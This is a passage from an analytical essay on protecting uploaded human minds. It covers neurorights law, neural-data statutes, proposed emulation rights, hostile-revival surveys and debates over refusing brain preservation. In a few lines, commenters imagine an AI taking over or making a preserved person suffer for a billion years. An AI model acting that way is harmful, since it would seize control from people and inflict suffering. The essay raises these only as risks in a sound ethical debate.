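In 2021 Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment, in Diario Oficial's *Ley Núm. 21.383* (2021), requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires legislation to protect brain activity and information from it.

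Guido Girardi, a senator who had proposed the amendment, soon brought a case against Emotiv, a San Francisco company. He had bought its headset, which records the brain's electrical activity. Because he used the free licence, Emotiv kept his recordings on its servers and he couldn't export them. The company replied that he had accepted its terms and could have withdrawn his consent. It also argued that the data it used for research were anonymous statistics, so the data protection law didn't cover them.

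The Supreme Court of Chile (2023) rejected this defence. It held that research on a person's data needs specific consent that states the purpose, and that a customer doesn't give such consent by accepting the terms of a purchase. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data and told the health and customs authorities to examine the headset.

The principle would help someone who had a scan made for her own revival, since neither a researcher nor the buyer of a bankrupt archive could rely on that consent to use the scan for another purpose. Emotiv's argument about anonymity would fail for an emulation, because she would know who she was. Deletion would be a worse remedy for her than for a customer whose recordings were kept, because deleting a running emulation would kill the person the court was trying to protect.

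UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in Samarkand in November 2025. According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, it covers products from design to disposal but isn't legally binding. In a brochure about it, UNESCO's national commissions express concern about neural data and any "other data that may be used to infer mental states", which would describe a brain scan well. Some definitions of neurotechnology come closer to describing an uploaded mind. One, quoted by Zaror Miralles, Bordachar Benoit and Trigo Kramcsák in a Chilean law journal, includes devices that emulate the structure and function of people's neural systems. Its wording matches a 2019 recommendation by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, which isn't binding either.

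American states have passed binding laws, but with narrower definitions. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* counted five such laws in 2026, with a sixth awaiting the signature of Delaware's governor. *Comparing New Neural Data Privacy Laws In 4 States* (Mathews, 2025) found that the first four all define neural data as information from measuring nervous system activity. The table adds details from Arnold & Porter's *Neural Data Privacy Regulation* (2025) and Future of Privacy Forum's *The "Neural Data" Goldilocks Problem*.

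| State | Activity covered | Limit on the protection |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Only data used, or intended for use, to identify someone |
| California | Brain, spinal cord and other nerves | Leaves out anything inferred from nonneural information, and binds only businesses above certain thresholds |
| Connecticut | Brain and spinal cord | Leaves out the other nerves |
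| Montana | The nervous system | Leaves out nonneural information |

A preserved brain has no activity, so the laboratory that slices and photographs it measures only structure. The scan would therefore fall outside all four definitions of neural data, though they cover a cheap headset's recording of the same woman. Colorado's wider category of biological data includes measurements of a person's "neural properties", as quoted in JD Supra's *You Read My Mind*. A scan could qualify if someone used it to identify her, as a thief would if he ran her upload to get past her bank's security questions.

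Her family would also depend on the state to enforce the law. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) reports that most of the neural-data bills introduced in 2026 leave enforcement to the state's attorney general, though a few, including bills in Illinois and Vermont, would let individuals sue.

### Laws that deny personhood to AI

In 2022 Idaho barred artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects from legal personhood. North Dakota passed a similar law in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Legislators mainly worried that courts might recognise rivers, animals and AI systems as persons.

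Whether an emulation is "artificial intelligence" in this sense is uncertain. A court could reason that she is a thinking computer program, which is what most people mean by the term. Her lawyer could reply that nobody designed her intelligence, which grew in a human brain, and that only the hardware is artificial. That argument would be much weaker under a bill introduced in Ohio in 2025, which defined AI to include software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions. The bill would also have declared all such systems nonsentient and barred them from owning property.

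Winning the argument about the term wouldn't make her a person, because the state would still need a reason to treat her as one. In North Dakota, she probably wouldn't be a person, although the company that stored the surgeon's scan would be, since corporations already have that status.

Laws that deny personhood to emulations would still allow a legislature to protect them. Idaho doesn't treat dogs as persons either, but it makes cruelty to them a crime. A similar statute could punish someone who abuses an emulation without deciding what an emulation is. It would give emulations much less than personhood would, because, like dogs, they still couldn't sue, refuse work or object to being sold.

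### Proposed rights

Sandberg would give emulations strict privacy protection and legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, since it is in a sense their body. Where the law doesn't let an emulation own anything, human trustees could own the hardware for her, much as every American state already lets people leave money in trust for a pet's care. But owning her hardware wouldn't protect a stolen copy, which runs on the thief's. If the law gave each emulation title to whatever machine she was running on, anyone could take over a data centre by secretly running a copy of himself there. A right to notice before a host switched her off would be less drastic, and ordinary hosts could accept it.

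A ban on copying or running an uploaded mind without authorisation would close the gap in computer misuse law. It would work best if possession were also a crime, as it is for images of child abuse, because the police could then act without proving what the thief had done with the file. The ban has to specify who can authorise a copy, because the original might agree to be copied for a week of work and the copies might object on the second day. George Dvorsky's list of rights for Gizmodo gives each mind the right to copy itself or refuse to, so a copy could refuse further copying but could not undo the copying that produced it.

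One proposal would treat all copies of a person as a single holder of rights with one shared vote, which would prevent someone from winning an election by copying himself. But if the copies had to share every right, a thief could weaken his victim's protection by copying her. Each copy needs its own full right not to be tortured, even if the copies share a vote.

Sandberg has raised the idea of a right to live in real time, which would protect emulations from hosts who ran them too slowly. A maximum speed would hinder torturers. With a limit of ten times normal speed, a thousand subjective years of torture would take a century, giving the police more time to intervene. The limit would also slow down emulations who wanted to think fast, and a thief who had already broken the law by copying an emulation would probably ignore it.

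A right to deletion is simple to apply to a stored scan, because the person who was scanned can request it. Once the scan is running, the original and the copy may disagree, and the copy has more at stake. A host could handle the original's request by running the copy in decent conditions and asking her. It is harder to say what police should do if they find a stolen copy in agony. They could pause her, but they would have to run her again to ask whether she wanted to live.

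Bostrom and Shulman (2022), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, hold that an AI capable of informed consent should not be made to work without it. They don't think consent is always enough, because someone could engineer it, or one unusually compliant individual could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass. They also recommend storing enough information about today's most advanced AI systems to reconstruct them later. Applied to human scans, that policy would conflict with a right to deletion, and even files kept for the uploaded person's benefit could be stolen.

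To keep the problem from arising, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called in *Artificial Suffering* (2021) for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. A moratorium would be easier to enforce than rules for hosts, because scanning a human brain takes a large laboratory, whereas a finished emulation might eventually run on a computer in someone's basement. Chomanski objects that a ban would give up the benefits of emulation and could create black markets run by unscrupulous people. A moratorium also wouldn't stop people from having their brains preserved, so there could be many preserved brains when it ended.

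### Chomanski's case for competing protectors

All these proposals need somebody to enforce them, and Chomanski doubts that any single authority could do it well. In his story, a genie offers to let a man called Balthasar turn a frozen embryo, which would otherwise never develop, into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The condition is that the child must carry an implant that only Balthasar controls and that lets him alter or kill the child.

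Nobody would have to vet or supervise Balthasar in a society where people always acted justly, and supervision wouldn't help in a society of sadists, because the supervisors would be just as cruel. Real people are mostly self-interested and often ignorant, so Chomanski concludes that whether Balthasar may accept depends on whether the institutions around him give him enough incentive to treat the child well. The same applies to scientists who build emulations and to the officials who oversee them.

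Chomanski then considers familiar kinds of oversight. The state could license people to create emulations, as the philosopher Hugh LaFollette once proposed for parents. But Christopher Freiman has argued that politics, more than evidence, would decide who got a parental licence, and Chomanski expects the same for emulations if creating them brought money or prestige. Inspectors could monitor hosts as child protection officers monitor parents, but several studies have found that mandatory reporting and investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing. University review boards could oversee the research, but there is no agreed way to measure whether such boards protect their subjects.

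Citizens could also challenge bad decisions through democratic institutions, as republican political philosophers recommend. Chomanski thinks most voters know too little about policy to notice when protection fails, and might not care enough about emulations to find out.

His alternative relies on emulations' ability to earn money. They would pay private agencies to protect them and switch agencies if the protection was poor. Agencies would have a reason to look for abuse because they could win customers whom their rivals had neglected. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, and countries would compete for their taxes by treating them well.

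The evidence Chomanski cites against public institutions is weaker than he makes it sound. A study that finds no benefit from investigating families doesn't show what would happen if nobody could investigate any family. The lack of a good measure for review boards doesn't show that they fail. Protection agencies don't exist, so he has no record of how they perform. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that competition among protection agencies in one territory would tend to leave a single dominant one, because customers want the agency that wins disputes. If Nozick was right, emulations would soon face the monopoly that Chomanski wants to avoid.

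Competition also protects only people who can leave. An emulation who wants to change agencies has to send a message, pay a bill and perhaps move her file, and her host controls all of these. So competition can't protect her unless somebody can already force the host to let her go.

### A captive who can't pay or call

The woman in the basement has no income, because the thief pays for the hardware and gives her no work. She can't sign a contract or learn that protection agencies exist. Chomanski notes that if uploading preserves a person's identity, people could sign up with an agency before their scan. The agency would then have a duty to look for her, but it would still have to notice that the file was missing. Someone would also have to keep paying its fee for as long as a copy might be running, perhaps for centuries after her family had died.

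An agency might rescue strangers in the hope that they would pay afterwards. In the earlier example, an emulation earns 1.10 an hour and costs 1.00 an hour to run. If she worked every hour of the year, she would have 876 left, and an agency that took half would get 438, which wouldn't cover the cost of searching a basement. A server with a thousand captives would be worth 438,000 a year, so agencies would look for forced-labor operations rather than individual sadists. Rescuers currently have no legal claim to such payments. People who save a ship's cargo at sea can claim a reward without a contract, but the passengers they save owe them nothing.

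Chomanski admits that his market wouldn't work for emulated animals, which can't make contracts. For them, he suggests letting other people sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages. This could also help a human captive. American law has a similar rule for fraud against the government, under which a private person who sues successfully keeps between 15 and 30 percent of what the government recovers. The reward gives people a reason to look for abuse, but also a reason to hope for it or arrange it. Chomanski hopes that companies insuring hosts against such lawsuits would limit this. Suing an abuser who has no money would be worthwhile only if the state paid the reward.

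### Finding the server

Philosophers and lawyers in the "neurorights" debate disagree about whether existing human rights cover threats to the mind. Kellmeyer, in *'Neurorights'*, thinks the larger problem is the lack of ways to apply the rights people already have. That problem would be even worse for emulations, because police are very unlikely to see a crime committed on a private computer.

The closest comparison is the law on images of child abuse, which has almost universal support. American companies must report the images they find on their systems, and in 2024 they and others sent more than 20 million reports to the national clearing house. Many companies find known images by comparing digital fingerprints. The surgeon's family could register a fingerprint of her stolen scan, and cloud companies could search for it. The search would fail if the thief encrypted the file or kept it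 on a machine that wasn't connected to the internet. It would also have to match her after she had been running for a while, since her stored state changes with every thought.

Governments could require every computer to report suspicious activity. Suppose a billion computers carry such a monitor, a thousand of them each hold one abused emulation, and the monitor catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging one in 100,000 of the others. The police would find 990 victims and also search about 10,000 innocent owners' machines, some of them running emulations. The monitor would also give thieves another way to break into computers.

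Voluntary inspection would intrude less on privacy, but how well it works depends on what members stand to lose. Members of the proposed association would inspect one another's computers and expel abusers. A company that trades with other members would fear expulsion, but someone who only wants to abuse a victim in private would never join. If the association used force to keep the technology from such a person, it would become something like a government.

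Inspectors would also have to distinguish abuse from frightening or painful experiences that some emulations might choose, as mountaineers do. If an emulation was in distress, an inspector would have to find out whether she had agreed to the experience, and her answer would mean little if the host had rewound her until she said yes.

Prison inspection offers a more limited model. A 2002 addition to the torture treaty lets international inspectors visit places of detention in the countries that have joined it and talk to prisoners in private. The Committee Against Torture also expects states to keep an official register of detainees and give them access to lawyers, doctors and relatives. A country could apply these rules to companies that host emulations, without searching anyone's home. But a host, unlike a prison governor, could keep one instance of a customer in comfort to show the inspectors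 while another suffers on a different machine, and neither would know about the other. The register would therefore have to list instances as well as names, and record every start and rewind.

A thief could also take the file abroad. Chomanski worries that jurisdictions might compete for research by narrowing what counts as abuse, and doesn't know how to prevent it. His proposal to let emulations choose their citizenship would reward countries that treat them better, because emulations that could move would go there. But it wouldn't help captives, whose hosts would choose the country for them.

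Hosts who avoid learning what their customers do are hard to punish, even in strict countries. In 2019 German police raided a former military bunker that housed servers for illegal online markets. In 2021 a court in Trier convicted eight people of belonging to a criminal organisation but not of aiding their customers' crimes, because it couldn't establish that they had known about each one.

The torture treaty partly addresses havens. A country that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must prosecute or extradite him, wherever he committed the crime. The Committee Against Torture adds that a state is responsible if it transfers a person to the custody of someone known to torture. If emulations counted as persons, a government could not legally hand one over to a foreign host with a record of abuse, and an official who had tortured one abroad would risk arrest whenever he travelled.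 The treaty would still not cover a private torturer unless the country he operated in knew what he was doing and let him continue.

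## Surveys and arguments on hostile revival

Someone who arranges to have their brain preserved today can't choose the host that will run them or know which laws will apply when it does. They risk hostile revival, which means being revived or emulated by someone who intends harm, or waking into conditions worse than death. Some people refuse preservation for this reason, and a few have argued that everyone should refuse it.

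### How common the fear is

Most surveys are about cryonics, also called biostasis. Its providers cool a person's brain or body after legal death and store it in liquid nitrogen, hoping that future medicine can revive the person. The *acx 2021 survey*, answered by about 2,500 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, comes closest to measuring fear of hostile revival. Respondents saw eight reasons against choosing biostasis and were asked which were strong and which was the strongest.

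| Reason against | Strongest reason | A strong reason |
|---|---|---|
| Too little scientific evidence that it preserves memory and identity | 32% | 80% |
| Too expensive | 24% | 78% |
| Worry about revival "in an unfavorable condition/state" | 15% | 58% |
| The organisation may not last | 8% | 72% |
| Too much hassle | 7% | 42% |
| Religion | 7% | 12% |
| Selfish | 5% | 19% |
| Social disapproval | 2% | 11% |

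Someone who worries about an "unfavorable condition" might be thinking of torture, but also of brain damage, poverty or loneliness, so the 15% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these readers who object mainly to hostile revival. Those who had the worry also said they would be much more interested if their closest friends and relatives signed up. The survey's author, who favours biostasis, thinks part of the worry comes from doing something strange alone. That seems right, since having friends there would make waking up less lonely but wouldn't prevent torture.

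Gillett, Brame and Kendiorra asked more detailed questions in *Comprehensive survey of United States internet users' sentiments towards cryopreservation* (2021). Their 1,478 respondents were Americans who answered Craigslist advertisements for a chance to win a $100 gift card. The most common concern, at 45%, was that their loved ones wouldn't be there when they woke. Another 29% worried that they wouldn't understand the society around them, and 28% that it would "hurt or be traumatic". Asked what would make them significantly more likely to sign up, 44% chose being able to set the conditions of their revival, the most popular answer, ahead of the 37% who chose a price as low as cremation.

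That is good evidence that people want some control over how they wake up, but the conditions they had in mind could range from a cure for their illness to the absence of a dictator. Stated intentions are also a poor guide here. In the same survey, 6% said they intended to be cryopreserved, but 81% of those had taken no formal step towards it.

Other surveys measured openness to cryonics. *Attitudes and acceptance toward the technology of cryonics in Germany* (Kaiser, Gross and colleagues, 2014) found that 22% could imagine it for themselves, in an online survey of 1,000 people weighted to represent the German population. *Swiss public attitudes to human cryopreservation* (Rodrigues dos Santos, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% of 249 Swiss adults were interested or had signed up. These two surveys' figures don't establish why the rest held back. Willingness also doesn't simply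 follow the perceived odds of success. In the Brain Preservation Foundation's *BPF's 2015 Attitudes About Brain Preservation Survey*, people with higher household incomes gave existing procedures a lower chance of working (12% against 15%) but were more likely to imagine signing up (37% against 25%).

These surveys mostly describe revival as a medical treatment. The German questionnaire, *Representative population survey*, defined cryonics as keeping the recently dead cold until better medicine could revive them. Respondents who pictured this kind of revival had no particular reason to consider that an uploaded mind could be copied or stolen.

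People state the fear much more clearly in online discussions, but these can't show how common it is. *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation*, a post on LessWrong, says that a few people had given the fear as their reason for rejecting cryonics. Commenters imagined a civilisation that punishes the dead for what it now considers sins, such as eating meat, and researchers who need a subject for their first attempt at revival. Another imagined that anyone could download brain files and that children would run them to learn programming. One commenter first called such futures absurd, but changed his mind when others pointed out that brutal dictators exist and that hostile emulated humans might care far more about hurting people than an indifferent AI would.

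This testimony comes from a narrow group of people. The Cryonics Society surveyed supporters of cryonics and found that many also called themselves transhumanists, life-extension enthusiasts or rationalists. LessWrong is the rationalists' best-known forum. The people who write most about hostile revival are also those who have thought most about revival in general.

### What neuroscientists and doctors expect

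If preservation destroyed everything that makes someone who they are, nobody could revive them, with good or bad intentions. *What are memories made of* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a 2024 survey of neuroscientists about this. Of the 312 respondents, 33 were specialists in the physical traces of memory and the rest had abstracts at a computational neuroscience conference.

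Respondents imagined a brain successfully preserved by chemical fixation followed by cold storage. Their median estimate of the chance that someone could in theory decode at least some long-term memories from it was 41%. For an emulation that reproduced the original's long-term memory behaviour, the median was 40%, or 62% if researchers had also recorded the brain's activity during life. The median respondent gave a human emulation a 10% chance by 2075 and a 50% chance by about 2125.

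In a later post, *According to doctors, how feasible is preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote that the typical respondent put the chance of preserving memories for eventual uploading at 40%. Answers to the decoding question clustered around 10% and around 75%, so the median falls between two groups and hardly represents a typical respondent. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes it less likely that the survey drew in enthusiasts for preservation.

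The same team surveyed 334 American doctors in October 2025 through Sermo, an online platform for medical professionals. In *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2026) report that 28% found it plausible that preservation could allow some form of revival, and 47% found it implausible. The doctors then read about a patient who was preserved within minutes of cardiac arrest, with tests showing that the brain was intact down to its synapses. Their median estimate of the chance that enough information survived for revival to be technologically possible was 25.5%.

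Both figures assume excellent preservation and do not account for whether the organisation will survive or whether anyone will choose to revive its patients, so neither is the chance that somebody who signs up today will wake. The blog readers were asked about an average person using existing procedures and organisations, and their median estimate was 1%.

The researchers have an interest in the results. Emil Kendziorra, who runs the company Tomorrow Biostasis, co-wrote both expert surveys and the Swiss and American surveys of the public. Zeleznikow-Johnston has written a book arguing that we should abolish death. Andrew McKenzie explains in *how likely is brain preservation to work* that it was unclear how far the public should trust any one person's judgment. That is a good reason to ask hundreds of people, but whoever writes the questions still influences the results.

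High estimates are partly bad news for someone who fears hostile revival. A thief could use a brain in which only some memories survived, even though it would be no use to a friend who wanted the whole person back. The neuroscientists were told to set moral and social consequences aside, so their answers don't cover who would do the reviving. The themes that Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues report from the doctors' written comments included scientific doubt, patients' autonomy, unequal access and false hope, but not fear of a bad future.

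### The case for refusing

The philosopher Daniel Story's essay *Cryonics* (Prindle Institute, 2022) disputes the usual argument for preservation, that a dead person has nothing to lose. He defines a trap as a situation in which someone's life has permanently stopped being worth living and she has lost the ability to end it. People with late-stage Alzheimer's disease are often in one. Preservation might lead to a trap, which ordinary death can't, so refusing it is arguably the safer bet.

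Story gives four examples of a bad revival. In the first, the patient wakes with severe dementia, and machines keep her alive for centuries. In the second, she can't adjust to a strange society that prevents suicide. In the third, historians use cruel methods to study her because few people from her century survive. In the fourth, a company uploads her to a virtual world and doesn't let residents end their lives, because it makes money from their activity. It runs her at 1,000 times normal speed for 50 calendar years, so she lives through 50,000 years of unbearable depression.

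The second example is the least convincing as a trap. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out that many of our ancestors carried on in conditions we would find intolerable. Strangeness alone probably wouldn't make life permanently not worth living for most people. The upload case is the most serious, because the host controls both how fast she runs and whether she can stop.

Whether the bet is worth taking depends on how likely a good revival is relative to a hostile one, and on how bad a hostile one would be. Let q be the chance that anyone revives her, s the share of revivals that are hostile, and G the value of a good one, and suppose a hostile revival is k times as bad as a good one is good. Leaving aside the cost, the expected value of preservation is q × [(1 − s)G − s × kG]. This is positive only if (1 − s)/s is greater than k. If a hostile revival is 1,000 times as bad as a good one is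 good, a good one has to be more than 1,000 times as likely as a hostile one.

| How many times as bad a hostile revival is as a good one is good | Largest share of revivals that can be hostile |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a million |

The chance of revival, q, cancels out of the comparison. Someone who accepts the neuroscientists' estimates and someone who puts q at 1% should reach the same conclusion about hostile revival if they agree on s and k. A low q matters only because it makes the fee of tens of thousands of dollars or more harder to justify.

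Story's upload case gives a k of 1,000 if a good revival lasts 50 years and a year of that depression is as bad as a good year is good. But this comparison assumes that her mind runs faster only in the bad future. A kind host with the same hardware could give her 50,000 good years in the same 50 years, which would bring k down to 1. People who give suffering extra weight would still set k higher.

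The same problem affects one commenter's question about preservation. She asked about a 2% chance that a government or an AI would make her suffer for a billion years. Even if the other 98% of outcomes were good, each would have to be worth more than 20 million good years to make up for it. The answer depends entirely on the billion years and the 2%, and the commenter didn't argue for either. Someone else could get the opposite answer by imagining a billion good years.

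Story admits that he doesn't know how likely a trap is, only that the chance isn't zero. His argument shows that "nothing to lose" is wrong, but not that refusing is better. Most people accept some risk of a trap when they choose to live into old age.

### Erasing people first

A reader of Hanson's *The Age of Em* took the argument much further and asked others online to find the mistake in it. The reader argued that an uploaded mind could last indefinitely, that thieves could copy it, and that some sadists have power. Given enough time, a copy of any uploaded person would almost certainly fall into the hands of a sadist, who could run many copies for as long as he liked. The reader concluded that the kindest thing would be to destroy people's brains before anyone could upload them.

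A possible capture becomes almost certain over time only if the danger doesn't fade. Suppose a sadist has a 1 in 10,000 chance of capturing an uploaded person each year. Over a century, their risk is about 1%, but over 10,000 years it is 63%, and over 100,000 years it is more than 99.99%. If the yearly risk instead halves every century, because security or law enforcement improves, their total risk never reaches 2%, however long they live. The risk could also grow as hardware gets cheaper and old copies pile up in forgotten archives, and nobody knows whether it is more likely to grow or shrink.

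Even if capture were inevitable, rescue would be too, by the same reasoning, provided that the police had some steady chance of finding her. If she has a 1 in 10,000 chance of capture each year when free and a 1 in 100 chance of rescue each year when captive, she will spend about 1% of her time in captivity in the long run. By the table above, her life is still worth having if captivity is less than about 100 times as bad as freedom is good. A captor who ran her faster than normal would increase the share of her experienced time spent in captivity.

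The reader defended the argument by noting that about 1% of people are psychopaths and that an American has roughly a 1% chance of suffering a violent crime in a given year. Over 1,000 years, at least one violent crime is nearly certain. But most victims of violent crime get away from their attackers, and the argument needs an attacker who never releases the victim. The reader also claimed that a household's monthly electricity, 900 kilowatt-hours, could run a mind as efficient as a brain for 100 years. At the brain's 20 watts, it would last about five years. A sadist could still afford that, if hardware ever gets that efficient.

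Hanson replied that if the total amount of torture matters, any growing future should alarm the reader, who should then want to end civilisation. If the proportion matters, he argued, most emulated experience won't be torture, because torture usually earns nothing and even rich sadists could account for only a small fraction of that experience. The reader answered that the happiness of other emulations, or of other versions of oneself, would be little comfort to the one being tortured.

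They were talking about different quantities. Suppose one emulated copy in a million is being tortured. Hanson is then right that torture makes up a tiny part of all experience, but a popular worker with a million copies has about a 63% chance that at least one of them is being tortured. The one-in-a-million chance is the relevant one if she wants to know which life to expect after her scan, but if she feels responsible for every copy of her, the 63% matters more, and she has a reason to limit how often anyone copies her.

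Hanson's estimate, like his argument about slavery, leaves out captors who aren't after profit, and it does nothing to protect the captive. But it is a good answer to the proposal to erase everybody, because erasure would also remove all the lives that nobody harms.

### Replies that work for some victims

Several commenters on LessWrong argued that a hostile power would not need preserved brains, because it could make new minds that didn't object to working. This is a strong reply to worries about forced labour, but a weaker one when someone wants a particular victim, such as an extortionist trying to frighten a surgeon's family, a regime that punishes the dead, or Story's historians. If a torturer would simply use someone else, refusing preservation might protect the person who refuses without reducing the total amount of torture. The fear of torture would then be a better reason to refuse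 for one's own sake than for the sake of others.

Another reply is that reviving someone is expensive, so whoever pays for it probably wishes them well. Merkle (2018) gives some support for this in *Revival of Alcor Patients*, published in the magazine of Alcor, a cryonics organisation in Arizona. He expects that much of the technology will need money from the cryonics community itself, including rich members who set up trusts before their own preservation and people with preserved relatives. The first revivals may well be paid for by people who love those being revived. But the expense shows only that the payer badly wants the person revived, possibly to exploit them. Once a laboratory has turned a brain into a file, starting it again costs little, and people with no strong feelings about the person could afford it.

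The proposal to erase other people also fails for reasons unrelated to the odds. A person may refuse preservation for herself, but her fear doesn't entitle her to destroy somebody else's brain. One participant in the discussion said he would fight anyone who tried to kill him to save him from future suffering. The reader who proposed erasure compared it to paying for anti-smoking advertisements, but smokers who see an advertisement can still choose to smoke. Others noted that the same reasoning would justify killing refugees or sick children who seemed likely to live painful lives. The reader accepted a comparison with burning heretics to save other people's souls, which should count against the argument.

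Refusing preservation also protects less than it seems to if the hostile power is strong enough. A government that could forcibly scan the preserved dead could presumably scan the living too, which is a reason to worry about such governments whether or not one chooses preservation.

### Promises and the out-clause

Merkle says Alcor's mission is to maintain its patients, preserve its members when the time comes, and eventually "restore to health and reintegrate into society all patients". He admits that Alcor had historically ignored the last part. He describes three possible methods of revival: repairing the frozen tissue with tiny robots, scanning it molecule by molecule and building a new copy, and scanning it to make an emulation.

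Alcor's promise to restore everybody's health rules out a cruel revival by Alcor itself, but it can't bind a successor. Story points out that the people making such promises today will very probably be dead before anyone can revive a patient. Respondents to the *acx 2021 survey* gave a median chance of 5% that their chosen organisation would keep them in storage for 200 years or until revival. If an organisation failed and its patients' brains thawed, nobody could revive them into a bad life. But a failed organisation might instead sell its patients, as 23andMe sold its customers' genetic data.

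Merkle argues that ethical rules will require extensive tests with simulations and emulations before anyone tries a revival method on a patient. These tests would protect patients, but if a human emulation woke in pain from a failed test, it would suffer the kind of harm that people who fear hostile revival worry about.

McKenzie proposed a different safeguard, which he calls an out-clause, in *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation*. Before dying, a person would list the circumstances in which she would want her preservation ended, and the organisation preserving her would end it if any of them arose. McKenzie's examples are a dangerous AI that is about to take over and a malevolent dictator whose army is approaching. The organisation has to act on the warning signs, because a hostile reviver wouldn't honour the clause.

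Whether such a clause helps depends on how often it would destroy someone who had a good future ahead. Suppose one revival in 1,000 would be hostile, and the warning signs would appear before 90% of hostile revivals and, as false alarms, before 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 people who would otherwise be revived, the clause would deprive about 50 of a good life and save 0.9 on average from a hostile host. It is worth having only for someone who thinks a hostile revival is more than about 55 times as bad as a good one is good. For someone who puts the figure at 1,000, the clause changes accepting revival from slightly worse than refusing it to clearly better.

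Commenters suggested several ways the clause could fail. An AI might take over too suddenly for anyone to act. The organisation might misread the instructions or use their vagueness as cover for corruption. A future government might make it illegal to carry them out. If revival is thousands of years away, people may no longer understand the language of the instructions. One commenter doubted that anyone could give informed consent to death in a future they knew almost nothing about. Another replied that knowing the probabilities should be enough, and was told that nobody knows them.

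A commenter who thought the bad outcome extremely unlikely suggested asking instead for deferment, which means staying in storage until conditions improve. This keeps the chance of a good revival, and it is closer to what Gillett and colleagues' respondents wanted when they asked to set the conditions for waking. But the brain would still be in the warehouse when the dictator's army arrived. Only the out-clause would leave him nothing to steal, because the brain would be destroyed, and that works only if nobody has scanned it. After a scan, the organisation would have to find and delete every copy, and a legal right to deletion wouldn't reach the ones that thieves had hidden.
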